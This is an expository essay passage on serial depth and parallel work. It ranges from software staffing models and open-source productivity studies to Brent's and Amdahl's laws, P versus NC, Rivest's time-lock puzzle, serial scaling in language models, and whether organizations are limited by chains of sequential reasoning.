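| Plan | Effort in person-months | Average team |
|---|---|---|
| Normal schedule | 100 | 7 |
| 75 percent of it, COCOMO 1981 | 123 | 11 |
| 75 percent of it, COCOMO II | 143 | 13 |
| 75 percent of it, Putnam | 316 | 29 |

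In all the models, shortening the schedule increases the total effort, but their estimates of the increase differ by more than a factor of two. Putnam's equation sets no minimum time, though effort rises rapidly as the schedule shrinks, whereas COCOMO allows no schedule shorter than 75 percent of the normal time. In 1995, Brooks repeated Boehm's finding that hardly any projects had succeeded in less than three quarters of the normal time, however many people worked on them.

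A 2019 article in Communications of the ACM promotes this limit as the "Shortest Possible Schedule Theorem" and treats it as a sounder guide than Brooks's law. The word "theorem" is too strong, because nobody has proved the limit from assumptions about how work divides. It is a pattern in past projects, and few managers may have attempted a faster schedule.

The records behind such models have a further weakness. Abdel-Hamid argued that a project's final cost and schedule depend partly on its first estimate. A team given 14 months may use all 14, even if it could have finished in 12. If managers set schedules with a formula, their records will tend to match it.

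QSM, an estimation software company founded by Putnam, compared large teams with average ones in its own project records. Large teams saved some time on small systems, but the advantage disappeared at about 100,000 lines of code. Their cost was about three times the average for a system of 50,000 lines and almost eight times the average for one of a million. They also left more defects. These results fit the idea that extra people save little time and add a lot of cost. But managers may assign large teams to the hardest projects, which would cost more and have more defects whatever the team's size.

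Tests on other data give only weak support to another assumption in COCOMO, that large programs need disproportionately more effort than small ones. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) describes a 2018 study in which Lavazza and colleagues analyzed industry projects, discarding more than half the records because of poor data. They couldn't establish economies or diseconomies of scale in most of the groups of projects they examined. Java and Visual Basic projects showed economies, while projects in the older language PL/I showed diseconomies.

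### Raymond's reply

Open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to, seemed to contradict Brooks's law, since some had hundreds of contributors and worked well. The programmer Eric Raymond explained this with the rule "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which he named Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system.

Raymond thought debugging divides well. Many people can search for faults at once without talking to one another, as long as each reports to whoever maintains the code. Brooks had called debugging serial, but both can be right, because Brooks was thinking of an unfinished program that stops at its first fault, and Raymond of a mostly working one that thousands of people use in different ways. Those users can search for faults in parallel, but the maintainers still have to check every repair.

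Schweik and English (2007), in *Brooks' Versus Linus' Law*, quote Raymond's wider objection that Brooks had assumed "everybody talks to everybody else". Raymond argued that most open-source contributors work on separate subtasks and deal only with a small core group, so the full communication overhead arises only within that group. This is consistent with Brooks's arithmetic, because such a team has far fewer links. The programmer Jamie Zawinski said that in most projects a few dedicated people write most of the code and the others contribute small repairs. If so, the number of listed developers should make little difference.

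Schweik and English tested these views on 107,747 projects hosted on the website SourceForge in 2006. They counted a project as successful if it had at least three releases spread over six months or more and more than a handful of downloads, and as abandoned if, for example, it had one or two releases and none in the past year. Among the 46,374 projects that had released something and could clearly be classed as either, the odds of success rose by nearly a quarter with each additional developer. About 26 percent of projects with one developer had succeeded, compared with 58 percent of those with six and 74 percent of those with eleven.

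They concluded that adding programmers improves a project's chances of success, but they also acknowledged a "chicken-egg problem", since success attracts developers. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people each start a project alone, and 250 of the projects are promising enough to succeed whether or not anyone else joins. Half of the promising projects attract a second developer, but only a tenth of the others do. Then 125 of the 200 projects with two developers succeed, or 63 percent, compared with 125 of the 800 with one developer, or 16 percent, even though the second developer didn't change the outcome of any project.

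Schweik and English thought the rise among small teams favored the view that developers produce success. The example has the same rise, so the rise alone can't show that they do. A surviving project also has more time to collect developers than one whose founder gave up after a month. To separate cause from effect, a researcher would have to count the developers first and then follow the projects, which Schweik and English proposed to do with records from several dates. That would still measure whether projects survive rather than how soon they finish.

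### Output that grows faster than the team

Later studies followed individual projects through time. Open-source developers submit their work in commits, which are recorded sets of changes to the code, so a project's history shows who contributed and when. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, divided the histories of 164 projects into periods of five days. In each, they compared the output R with the number c of developers who had been active. They found that

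R grows as c^β, with β about 4/3 on average

An exponent of 1 would mean output grows in proportion to the number of people. With an exponent of 4/3, doubling the number of people multiplies output by about 2.5, so each person produces about a quarter more. The exponent varied a lot among projects. The effect appeared mostly in projects with no more than 30 to 40 developers in total, and Sornette and colleagues suggested that the work of coordination weakens it in larger ones.

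They offered two explanations. In the first, one commit prompts others, for instance when somebody notices a mistake and repairs it. The second depends on how unequal the contributions are. Suppose the share of developers who make more than r commits falls as 1/r^μ, with μ below 1. The largest contributor in a group of c people then typically makes a number of commits that grows as c^(1/μ), and accounts for so much of the total that the total grows in the same way. If μ is 0.75, the total grows as c^(4/3). This can happen without developers helping each other, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who makes an enormous number of commits.

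For the Apache web server, Sornette and colleagues measured μ at 0.92, which predicts an exponent of about 1.1. They observed 1.5, so unequal contributions alone explain only a small part of the effect there. Across all the projects, they found limited support for the predicted relation between the exponent and the spread of contributions.

A simpler explanation may be that deadlines raise both output and the number of active developers, since only people who commit something during the five days count as active. Suppose a project has eight developers throughout. In a quiet week, four of them make two commits each, and in the week before a release, all eight make five each. The number of active developers doubles and output rises from 8 commits to 40, although nobody has joined. The deadline caused both increases, so a manager should not expect a similar gain from hiring four more people.

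Ingo Scholtes and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2016 from 58 projects with more than 580,000 commits. They counted everyone who had contributed in the past 295 days as a team member and measured output by the number of characters changed. Output per person fell as the team grew, a pattern called the Ringelmann effect after Maximilien Ringelmann, who described it in 1913. Many contributors commit only once, which could have exaggerated the fall, but it persisted when Scholtes and colleagues excluded them.

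### Different projects or different methods?

The two groups' results may differ because they studied different projects. Most of Sornette's had fewer than 50 contributors, while Scholtes chose projects with more than 50. Gut and Goldman tested this explanation by applying each method to both sets of projects. They then changed one feature of each method that seemed likely to bias it. The table shows the number of projects whose output grew proportionally more than their team.

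| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Sornette's, keeping all periods | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes's | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Scholtes's, without the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

For both sets of projects, the results depended largely on the method. Gut and Goldman could reproduce Sornette's exponents only by averaging over the 250-day periods in which the link between team size and output was statistically significant. This excluded periods in which a larger team produced hardly any more. Including them reduced the average exponent by about 15 percent, which would lower 4/3 to roughly 1.14.

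Scholtes's method had a bias in the other direction. When a team first puts a project online, it may upload code it wrote earlier. The record then shows a tiny team with an enormous output, which makes every later, larger team look unproductive. Leaving out the first 330 days removed much of this effect.

The corrections don't settle the dispute. Gut and Goldman measured the disagreement as the difference between the two samples in the percentage of projects with faster-than-proportional growth. It was 99 points at first and still 49 with both corrections and all the projects in both samples. They left open whether the length of the time windows matters. It probably does, because counting the people active in five days produces the release-week effect described above, and counting everyone from the past 295 days includes people who have already left.

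Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, assembled a better sample by dividing projects into ten size classes and taking similar numbers from most of them. The resulting 201 projects had teams of two to more than 1,700 people. They also merged each developer's multiple accounts and removed unusually large commits. Larger teams produced less per person on every measure of output they tried.

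Gote and colleagues conjecture that the earlier disagreement is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Developers who edited code by many colleagues were more productive, and among teams of up to about 50 people, larger teams had more such contacts. Among teams with the same number of contacts, output per person fell with size. But in a sample dominated by small projects, the increase in contacts could hide that fall and even make larger teams look more productive. The swap of methods suggests that this effect explains only a small part of the disagreement, since Scholtes's method found falling productivity in most of Sornette's small projects too.

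Gote and colleagues estimated that doubling a team reduces output per person by 22 to 30 percent, after adjusting for contacts and for how often people edited one another's code. Without the adjustments, their coefficients imply a reduction of 13 to 21 percent. The unadjusted range may be more useful to a manager, because a growing team normally gains contacts too. Contacts are also partly a result of productivity, since someone who edits more code touches more people's work. Team size alone explained at most 11 percent of the variation.

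All of these figures are consistent with larger teams producing more in total. If output per person falls by 30 percent when a team doubles, total output still rises by 40 percent. If it falls by 13 percent, total output rises by 74 percent. These are diminishing returns, whereas on Brooks's curve adding people eventually slows the whole team. The open-source records best support the view that extra people increase output, but less than in proportion to their number.

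The distribution of work also seems to matter. Gut and Goldman describe a study by Murić and colleagues of projects with fewer than 20 contributors, in which productivity was higher when a few developers did most of the work and the others contributed occasionally. Gut and Goldman note the resemblance to Brooks's surgical team, though in open source nobody appoints the main developers.

### Who joined a late project?

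Few open-source projects have a fixed finishing date, so new contributors usually have no schedule to delay. Researchers can use these projects' records to study whether larger teams produce less per person, which is a question about coordination, but can rarely use them to study what happens when a manager adds people to meet a deadline. The table sorts the evidence by what the researchers observed.

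| Evidence | What the researchers observed | People added to a late project? |
|---|---|---|
| Abdel-Hamid and Madnick | A simulated project with different staffing | Only in simulation |
| Stutzke | A project that doubled its staff after a slip | Yes, once |
| British study cited by McConnell | How many managers of runaway projects added staff | Yes, but without a comparison |
| Putnam, Boehm and QSM | Projects of different sizes, schedules and staffing | No |
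| Schweik and English | Number of developers and success at one date | No |
| Sornette and colleagues, Scholtes, Gote and colleagues | Output and team size in open-source projects | No |

A direct test would compare late projects that added people with similar ones that didn't. This is difficult with ordinary records because managers hire when they are most worried, so the projects that add people may already be in worse shape. Recording the remaining work just before each decision on whether to add people would help, but McConnell pointed out that the amount of remaining work is what managers of late projects are least likely to know.

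## Serial depth in the theory of computation

A manager can't calculate a finishing date from the amount of remaining work alone, because some steps have to wait for others. Computer scientists faced the same problem when they began splitting programs among many processors. They describe a job by its total work, W, and its serial depth, D, the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. Both are measured by the time one worker would take, and both apply equally well to people. In the earlier job of twelve one-month steps, four of which had to follow one another, W is twelve months and D is four.

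### How W and D limit the finishing time

Suppose P equally fast workers share a job and spend no time communicating. In one hour they can do at most P hours of work, so they need at least W/P hours to do all W hours of it. They also need at least D hours to get through the longest chain of dependent steps. Their finishing time T is therefore at least the larger of W/P and D.

The mathematician Richard Brent showed in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974) that they don't have to take much longer than that. If they organize the work sensibly, then

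T ≤ (W − D)/P + D

Brent's formula follows from cutting the job into one-hour steps and sorting them into layers. The first layer holds the steps that need no earlier result, the second holds the steps that need only results from the first, and so on. There are D layers, because the longest chain has D steps. The P workers finish each layer before starting the next. A layer of w steps takes them w/P hours, rounded up to a whole hour, which is never more than (w − 1)/P + 1. Adding this bound over all D layers gives the formula.

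Take a project with 10,000 hours of work and a serial depth of 500 hours.

| Workers | Hours, at least | Hours, at most | Speedup, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2,400 | 4.2 |
| 20 | 500 | 975 | 10.3 |
| 100 | 500 | 595 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 510 | 19.6 |

With 20 workers, the time depends on where the long chain lies. If 20 steps are ready in every hour, nobody waits and the project takes 500 hours. If everything else needs the final result of the chain, 19 people wait for 500 hours, and then all 20 share the other 9,500 hours of work, which takes another 475 hours.

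Going from 20 workers to 1,000 saves at most 475 hours. An employer who pays all 1,000 until the end pays for about 510,000 hours to get 10,000 hours of work. The speedup can't exceed W/D, which is 20 here, however many workers there are. A method with a chain half as long, however, would let 1,000 workers finish in about 260 hours.

The "at most" column is a guarantee for processors that share results instantly. People need training and meetings, so a real team could take longer. The calculation also requires knowing in advance which steps depend on which.

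### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a simpler version of this argument in 1967. Suppose a fraction s of the work allows only one worker at a time, and the rest divides perfectly. Then the speedup with P workers is

1 / (s + (1 − s)/P)

If a tenth of the work is serial, 10 workers finish 5.3 times as fast as one worker, 100 workers finish 9.2 times as fast, and 1,000 finish 9.9 times as fast. The speedup never reaches 10, because the serial tenth takes the same time however many workers there are.

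Amdahl's formula gives the same time as Brent's upper limit if s equals D/W. In the 10,000-hour project, s is 5 percent, and both formulas give a speedup of 10.3 for 20 workers. Amdahl's law therefore describes the bad case, in which nobody can do anything else while someone works through the chain.

In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson replied that people with bigger computers usually run a bigger problem in the same time, rather than the same problem faster. Suppose 100 processors run for 100 hours, but only one is working for ten of those hours. Together they complete 10 + 90 × 100 = 9,010 hours of work, a speedup of 90.1 over a single processor.

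This is consistent with Amdahl's law. The ten serial hours are only 0.1 percent of the 9,010 hours of work, and his formula also gives a speedup of 90.1 for that fraction. Amdahl assumed that the problem stays the same size as the number of processors grows, while Gustafson assumed that the running time stays the same.

Gustafson's reply works best when the serial part doesn't grow with the problem, but it often does. In a weather simulation, each moment depends on the one before. If forecasters halve the width of the squares on their map, they have four times as many squares, which the processors can update at once. But they usually also have to halve the simulated time between updates. The total work goes up eightfold and the serial depth doubles, so four times as many processors still take twice as long. The reply is also little help to someone waiting for one particular answer.

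### Running totals

W and D describe one way of doing a job, and another way may have a much shorter chain. The standard example is running totals, which theorists call prefix sums. The task is to find the total after each number in a list, such as 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6. The obvious method adds each number to the previous total. Each addition needs the result of the one before it, so eight numbers take seven additions in a row.

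With a worker for each position, three rounds are enough. In the first round, each worker adds the value one place to the left to their own. In the second, they add the value two places to the left, and in the third, the value four places to the left. Workers with no value that far to the left leave their own unchanged.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
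| Start | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Round 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| Round 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 19 | 17 | 22 |
| Round 3 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 14 | 23 | 25 | 31 |

The method works because the grouping of additions doesn't affect the result. After one round each position holds the sum of up to two numbers, after two rounds up to four, and after three rounds up to eight. Doubling the length of the list therefore adds only one round. A list of 1,048,576 numbers takes 20 rounds instead of more than a million additions in a row. The method performs about 20 million additions in total instead of one million, though more refined versions need only about two million additions in about 40 rounds.

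Brent found a similar shortcut for nested formulas such as 3 + 2 × (5 + 4 × (1 + 6 × ...)), which lets work on the outer brackets begin before the innermost one is finished. If x is any one number or bracket in such a formula, the whole formula equals (ax + b)/(cx + d), where a, b, c and d don't depend on x. One group of processors can therefore work out a, b, c and d while another evaluates x, and each group can split its own part in the same way. With enough processors, a formula containing 1,000 numbers takes about 40 rounds, however deeply it is nested.

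In both cases the long chain came from the method, not the task. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) makes the same point with sorting. If each processor sorts part of a list and the processors then merge their parts in pairs, a single processor has to go through the whole list in the last merge, so adding processors soon stops helping. But with one processor for every pair of items, the processors can make all the comparisons at once and then count how many other items each item beats, which gives its final position. Adding up the counts in a tree takes about ten rounds for 1,000 items, although it requires a million processors.

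### P, NC and P-complete problems

A problem may have a shallow method that no one has found, so theorists classify it by the best method that could exist. They measure how that method's running time grows with n, the length of the input.

The class P contains the problems that one computer can solve in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. The class NC contains those that can be solved in a time limited by a fixed power of the logarithm of n, using a number of processors limited by a fixed power of n. For an input of length one million, the base-2 logarithm is about 20 and its square is about 400, so a problem in NC might take hundreds of rounds when one computer would need millions of steps.

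Every problem in NC is also in P, because one computer can do the work of all the processors in turn. Nobody knows whether every problem in P is also in NC. A problem is inherently serial, in the technical sense, if it is in P but not in NC, so there are no such problems if the two classes are the same.

The best candidates are the P-complete problems. A problem in P is P-complete if there is a fast parallel way to translate every other problem in P into it. The usual example is the circuit value problem, which asks whether the final gate of a given logic circuit outputs a 1 for given inputs. A gate's output depends on the gates that feed it, so the obvious method evaluates the gates in order. Since every problem in P can be translated this way, a fast parallel method for evaluating circuits would put all of P into NC.

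Greenlaw and colleagues list P-complete problems from graph theory, geometry, logic, games and other fields, and nobody has found a fast parallel method for any of them. The lecture notes *Parallel complexity theory* explain why this counts as evidence that P and NC differ. One team's failure after a little work shows very little, but a fast parallel method for one P-complete problem would yield one for all the others, so the failures of the many researchers who worked on those count too. This is good reason to believe that the two classes differ, as most theorists do, but it isn't a proof.

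Even if they are right, "inherently serial" has a narrower meaning than it seems to. Suppose the best method for some problem takes n³ steps, with a longest chain of n steps. For an input of length 1,000, that is a billion steps and a chain of 1,000. By Brent's formula, a million processors could finish within about 2,000 rounds, 500,000 times faster than one processor. The problem still falls outside NC, because n eventually exceeds any power of log n. A P-complete problem may therefore still include plenty of work that a large group can do in parallel.

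### A puzzle designed to be serial

In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (1996), the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner set out to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it until a chosen amount of time had passed. A bidder might use this to seal a bid until an auction closes, for example. The cryptographers wanted a task that a large group could not finish sooner by dividing the work, and like Brooks, they compared such a task to having a baby.

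The simplest idea is to encrypt the message with a short key and let people try every key. This fails because the search can be split evenly among computers, so 1,000 of them finish 1,000 times sooner. Someone could also happen to try the right key early.

Their solution was repeated squaring. The setter multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product, n. The solver squares a given number, divides by n and keeps the remainder, then repeats these steps on each new remainder, for t squarings in all. The last remainder unlocks the message.

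As a small example, let n be 77, which is 7 × 11, and start with 2. The first three squarings give 4, 16 and 256, which leaves a remainder of 25 when divided by 77. The next three, again keeping only the remainders, give 9, 4 and 16, so the answer after six squarings is 16.

The setter can use the primes to get the answer faster. Subtracting one from each prime and multiplying the results gives 6 × 10 = 60. Six squarings raise 2 to the power 2⁶, or 64, and the setter can replace 64 with its remainder after division by 60, which is 4. Then 2⁴ is 16, the same answer. With a large n and trillions of squarings, this shortcut reduces years of computing to a moment. But it requires the product corresponding to 60, and computing that from n alone is as hard as finding the primes, which nobody knows how to do for numbers of several hundred digits.

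Without the primes, the best known method is to do the squarings one after another. Rivest and colleagues concluded that "Having many computers is no better than having one", although a fast computer is better than a slow one. They allowed for a little parallel work inside each squaring, since several processors can share a long multiplication. They didn't prove that no shortcut exists. Serial depth can also depend on what the worker knows, since the setter, who knows the primes, can do the same task in far fewer sequential steps than the solver.

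In 1999 Rivest set a puzzle of this kind for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. The solution would open a time capsule, and he wanted the puzzle to take 35 years to solve. Twenty years later, in a talk titled *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, he described how he had calculated the number of squarings it should require. A computer of 1999 could do about 3,000 squarings a second. He assumed that computers would get 22 percent faster each year until 2012 and 7.5 percent faster each year after that, and he set the number at about 80 trillion. At the 1999 speed, that many squarings would have taken more than 800 years.

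Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the puzzle in April 2019, 15 years early. According to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* (2019), he used an ordinary Intel processor for about three and a half years. A thousand such processors would not have finished sooner. His run averaged more than 700,000 squarings a second, about 240 times the 1999 rate, whereas Rivest's assumptions imply a gain of only about 22 times by 2019.

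A second team finished the following month, after only two months of computing. It used a new squaring algorithm on a programmable chip and averaged about 15 million squarings a second. Rivest said that nobody had found a way around the chain of 80 trillion squarings, but that each squaring had become much faster than he predicted.

He then set a harder puzzle. According to ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019), it requires 2⁵⁶ squarings, about 900 times as many as before, and uses a larger n. According to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*, it should last at least 15 years. At the second team's speed, solving it would take about 150 years.

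### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Researchers have recently applied these ideas to machine learning, which owes much of its progress to doing more computation in parallel. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) claim that more parallel computation isn't enough for many important problems, and that progress on reasoning, decision-making and predicting changing systems also requires more steps in sequence. They call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside the complexity class TC, which is the same as NC.

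Most current language models are transformers, which process all of their input at once through a fixed number of layers. A transformer with 96 layers takes 96 sequential steps to choose the next token, however long the input is. A longer input only adds parallel work within each step. If the number of sequential steps a problem needs grows with its length, one pass through the model can't solve it in general.

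The model can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning. Each new token takes another pass through the layers and can build on the tokens before it, so serial depth grows with the number of tokens written. By Liu and colleagues' count, writing 32,768 tokens with a 96-layer model takes more than three million sequential steps.

They also prove that diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise from it over many rounds, don't gain depth in the same way. Under certain conditions, including an output of fixed size, a diffusion model can't solve a problem that is too deep for a network with a fixed number of layers, even with unlimited rounds. A process can therefore take many steps without gaining the serial depth that such problems require.

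Liu and colleagues propose four kinds of inherently serial problem:

- **Cellular automata.** These are rows of cells that change according to simple rules. In one called Rule 110, each cell is on or off, and its next state depends only on itself and its two neighbors. Rule 110 can imitate any computer, so predicting a distant row generally means working through the rows before it.
- **Moving bodies.** Physicists have shown how to build a computer, in principle, from colliding billiard balls. Predicting where such balls end up is then as hard to parallelize as running a program.
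- **Sequential decisions.** An early choice affects which choices come later. Liu and colleagues construct examples in which even a nearly optimal decision rule is inherently serial.
- **Mathematical questions.** The solution to a school word problem is a network of small calculations, some of which need the results of others, much like the gates in a circuit.

The case is strongest for the first two, where the steps can imitate a computer, and weaker for school mathematics. A circuit with a million gates may have a very long chain, but a typical word problem takes only a handful of steps, so the theory is of little use there. If each intermediate result is used only once, the calculation is also an ordinary formula, and Brent's shortcut applies. The comparison with circuits requires results that feed into several later steps.

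They also cite experiments in which models that wrote one long chain of reasoning did better across four mathematics benchmarks than models that used the same number of tokens for several shorter attempts and took a majority vote. In another experiment, a network with eight narrow layers controlled a simulated humanoid body better than one with four layers that were 16 times as wide.

These results fit the hypothesis but don't test it very directly. Majority voting is a crude way to use parallel work, because no attempt can build on another. It could do worse than a long chain even on a problem that would divide well if the workers shared their results. And a deeper network may simply be easier to train for a particular task.

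Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a serial problem is useful only if TC and P are different, which nobody has proved. They also acknowledge that their arguments concern the hardest cases of a problem, and that the cases found in practice may be easier. The arguments apply only to models that have finished training. Liu and colleagues tried to extend the theory to training itself and report that they failed.

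### Approximate answers, lucky guesses and other routes

A P-complete problem may be hard to parallelize only when the answer must be exact in every case. Greenlaw and colleagues open their book with an imaginary engineer whose company wants a faster way to design its product. When she can't find a parallel method, proving that the problem is P-complete gives her a reason to ask her boss for an easier version. A planner might similarly simplify a problem by looking ten moves ahead instead of a hundred, which cuts the chain of sequential steps to a tenth. Simplifying doesn't always work, since some P-complete problems are hard to parallelize even approximately.

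Another way to shorten a chain is to guess its intermediate results. If somebody guesses the result of every step, many workers can check simultaneously that each step follows from the one before. If all the checks pass, the group has its answer almost at once. But the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain, as Liu and colleagues point out in a footnote. With two equally likely results at each step, a chain of 20 steps takes about a million guesses on average, and a chain of 100 takes about 10³⁰.

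Those figures assume blind guessing. If the guesser is right 90 percent of the time at each step, and each attempt is independent, 20 steps take about eight attempts and 100 steps take about 38,000. A group with good intuition could therefore get through a moderately long chain much faster than its serial depth suggests, but it would waste a lot of work. Guessing wouldn't help with Rivest's puzzle, where each intermediate result has hundreds of digits and no known pattern.

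The theory also takes the problem as given, while people usually want to solve it for the sake of some other goal. Someone who wanted the contents of the MIT time capsule could have broken it open without solving the puzzle. A chemist who can't predict how a molecule will behave might make it and measure it, or choose another molecule that does the same job. Complexity theory defines serial depth for a precisely stated problem, but a research goal usually leaves open which problem to solve. Whether discovery itself has a serial depth is therefore a separate question.

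## Whether serial depth caps what an organization can think

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argued that discovery has a serial depth. He treated time, meaning the ability of events to happen one after another, as an economic resource, and proposed "serial causal depth" as a more descriptive name for it. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, and the inventors of the transistor had to know about electricity first. On this view, the twenty-first century differs from the eleventh because of a long series of discoveries that would have been much harder to make in parallel.

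Applied to organizations, the idea leads to an argument with three premises:

1. Some intellectual tasks have great serial depth.
2. An organization takes each step no faster than its members do.
3. No reorganization removes the chain of steps.

If all three are true, an organization can't finish such tasks much sooner than its best members could, however many people it employs. This limits its speed, but a slow group with enough time may still reach an answer that would take one person several lifetimes. The stronger claim that there are problems an organization of ordinary people could never solve needs separate support.

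The second premise has a counterpart in the brain. A neuron can fire only about a hundred times a second, so anything a person does in one second can involve at most about a hundred steps in sequence, although billions of neurons may take part. Feldman and Ballard pointed out this limit in 1982, and neuroscientists call it the hundred-step rule. More neurons would allow more work in each step but no more steps. Similarly, a company that hires more people gets more done in an hour, but each person still takes just as long to read a page or follow a proof.

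### Go and aircraft

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Yudkowsky's article on the explanatory website Arbital, argues that companies have no basic speed advantage over their employees because "speed does not parallelize". It says Boeing's best passenger aircraft is probably far better than any that one of its engineers could design alone. But if a company the size of Microsoft had played the board game Go in 2010, when the best players were still human, it probably couldn't have played far above the level of its strongest player, so it would have lost to the world champion. The article classes corporate strategy with Go rather than with aircraft design, and adds that companies are usually strategically dumber than their smartest employee.

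The Go example is plausible, but a long chain of steps isn't the obvious reason for it. A company could have separate groups study each promising move and the possible replies at the same time. The hard part is then judging which of the resulting positions is best. Strong players can't put everything they see in a position into words, so a committee can't easily combine its members' judgments. Groups may also do better than the example suggests. A crowd of thousands lost an internet chess game to Garry Kasparov in 1999, but Yudkowsky thought it had played at a far higher level than its best individual members.

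The claim about strategy is harder to assess because a company's success also depends on luck, money and rivals. The claim rests on a general impression of how companies behave.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* between three ways a mind might greatly surpass people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence works at least as fast as a person but thinks much better. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, says that companies come closest to the collective kind, although Bostrom reserved the term for something much more powerful than today's organizations. A company can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once.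 But no number of people could write an operating system in a minute or play great chess at one second per move. The site also says that ten thousand average physicists probably could not have invented general relativity.

One reader objected in a comment that a group organized cleverly enough might gain depth or even speed, because its members could jointly imitate a greater mind. Under the hundred-step rule, a brain takes a hundred steps in one second. If people stood in for its neurons, and each needed five seconds to take in the incoming signals and respond, those steps would take more than eight minutes. With enough people and perfect instructions, the group might match the quality of the greater mind's thinking, but it would think 500 times more slowly.

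### How serial is research?

Yudkowsky used the chip maker Intel as his business example of serial research. Intel spent about 17 percent of its sales on research, so doubling its research staff would have been difficult but possible. It hadn't doubled the staff to bring out new generations of chips twice as fast. Yudkowsky inferred that Intel expected its largest future gains to come from discoveries that could only be made after its current ones.

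This is evidence about what was worth paying for, not what was possible. Yudkowsky acknowledged in a note that a company chooses its research staff by weighing what it can find now against what will be easier to find later. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on a draft, added that Intel might also be waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

The economist Richard Nelson had studied a similar choice for the US Air Force half a century earlier. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), he recommended developing several designs at once when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system. He also recommended spending faster on each project if time is important.

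Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, retells Nelson's example of a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. There is a 40 percent chance that the tests reveal a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is a poor one, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build n prototypes at once and then develop a good one, if there is one. The chance that they are all poor is 0.6ⁿ, so on average

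months = 40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ

cost in millions = 50 + 10n + 50 × 0.6ⁿ

| Prototypes built at once | Expected months | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0 | $90.0 million |
| 2 | 50.8 | $88.0 million |
| 3 | 46.5 | $90.8 million |
| 4 | 43.9 | $96.5 million |
| 5 | 42.3 | $103.9 million |

The second prototype saves both time and money because it reduces the chance of having to develop a poor design. Each further prototype saves less time and raises the cost. If a month's delay costs the Air Force $1 million, three prototypes are best. The search for a good design divides well among parallel prototypes, but testing and development have to happen in sequence. Since each takes 20 months, the project takes at least 40 months however many prototypes the Air Force builds.

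It also shows why Intel's behavior is hard to interpret. An Air Force with two prototypes could build four and finish about seven months sooner, but this would cost $8.5 million more. If it declined, an observer might conclude that the work was serial, even though part of it was perfectly parallel and not worth the extra money to speed up.

Scherer criticized Nelson for comparing only different numbers of simultaneous prototypes. The Air Force could instead build one, abandon it if it proved poor, and try again, up to three times. That would cost $80.4 million on average and take 65.7 months. Building three at once would cost about $10 million more and save 19 months. In this example, the Air Force learns nothing about the next prototype from a failed one. Scherer noted that the case for working in series is stronger when one attempt improves the prospects of later ones. This kind of learning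 gives research its serial depth.

Real projects contain both kinds of work. Edison reportedly tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his electric lamp. In 1934, DuPont's chemists made 81 related compounds while searching for what became nylon, and pursued five further. The United States initially supported five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb and carried four into production. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, which draws on studies of actual projects, points out that working on several approaches also gives managers better information and keeps their options open.

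It also seemed to Yudkowsky that science had advanced no faster from 1970 to 2010 than from 1930 to 1970, despite a vast increase in the number of scientists. He didn't claim much for this evidence and admitted that he knew most fields only from a great distance. Serial depth would explain the pattern, since extra scientists would have nothing useful to do until the next discovery arrived. But it could also arise because problems get harder as the easy ones run out, or because scientists cling to old theories until they retire.

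Yudkowsky thought the most plausible explanations for science's slow progress lay in how people organize it. If he was right, better institutions could speed science up, and the slow progress is only weak evidence of how deep the problems are.

### Ten minutes each

If people could split hard thinking into small pieces, it would matter less how far any one person could follow a chain of reasoning. Research on factored cognition tests whether this is possible by breaking an intellectual task into parts that someone can do without knowing the whole task. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an early experiment from autumn 2018 in which 103 volunteers worked on mathematical programming problems.

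Each player had ten minutes to read the problem and earlier players' notes and code, add something, and pass everything on to someone who had seen none of it. A player working alone would have needed an estimated 20 to 90 minutes per problem. In 48 total hours of work, the volunteers started 40 problems and solved four.

At the estimated solo speed, 48 hours would have been enough to solve at least 32 problems. The comparison is rough, because nobody solved the same problems alone under controlled conditions. The players had little practice at working in relay, and they spread their effort thinly, so only 25 of the problems had more than five players. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay work by inexperienced players is probably less efficient.

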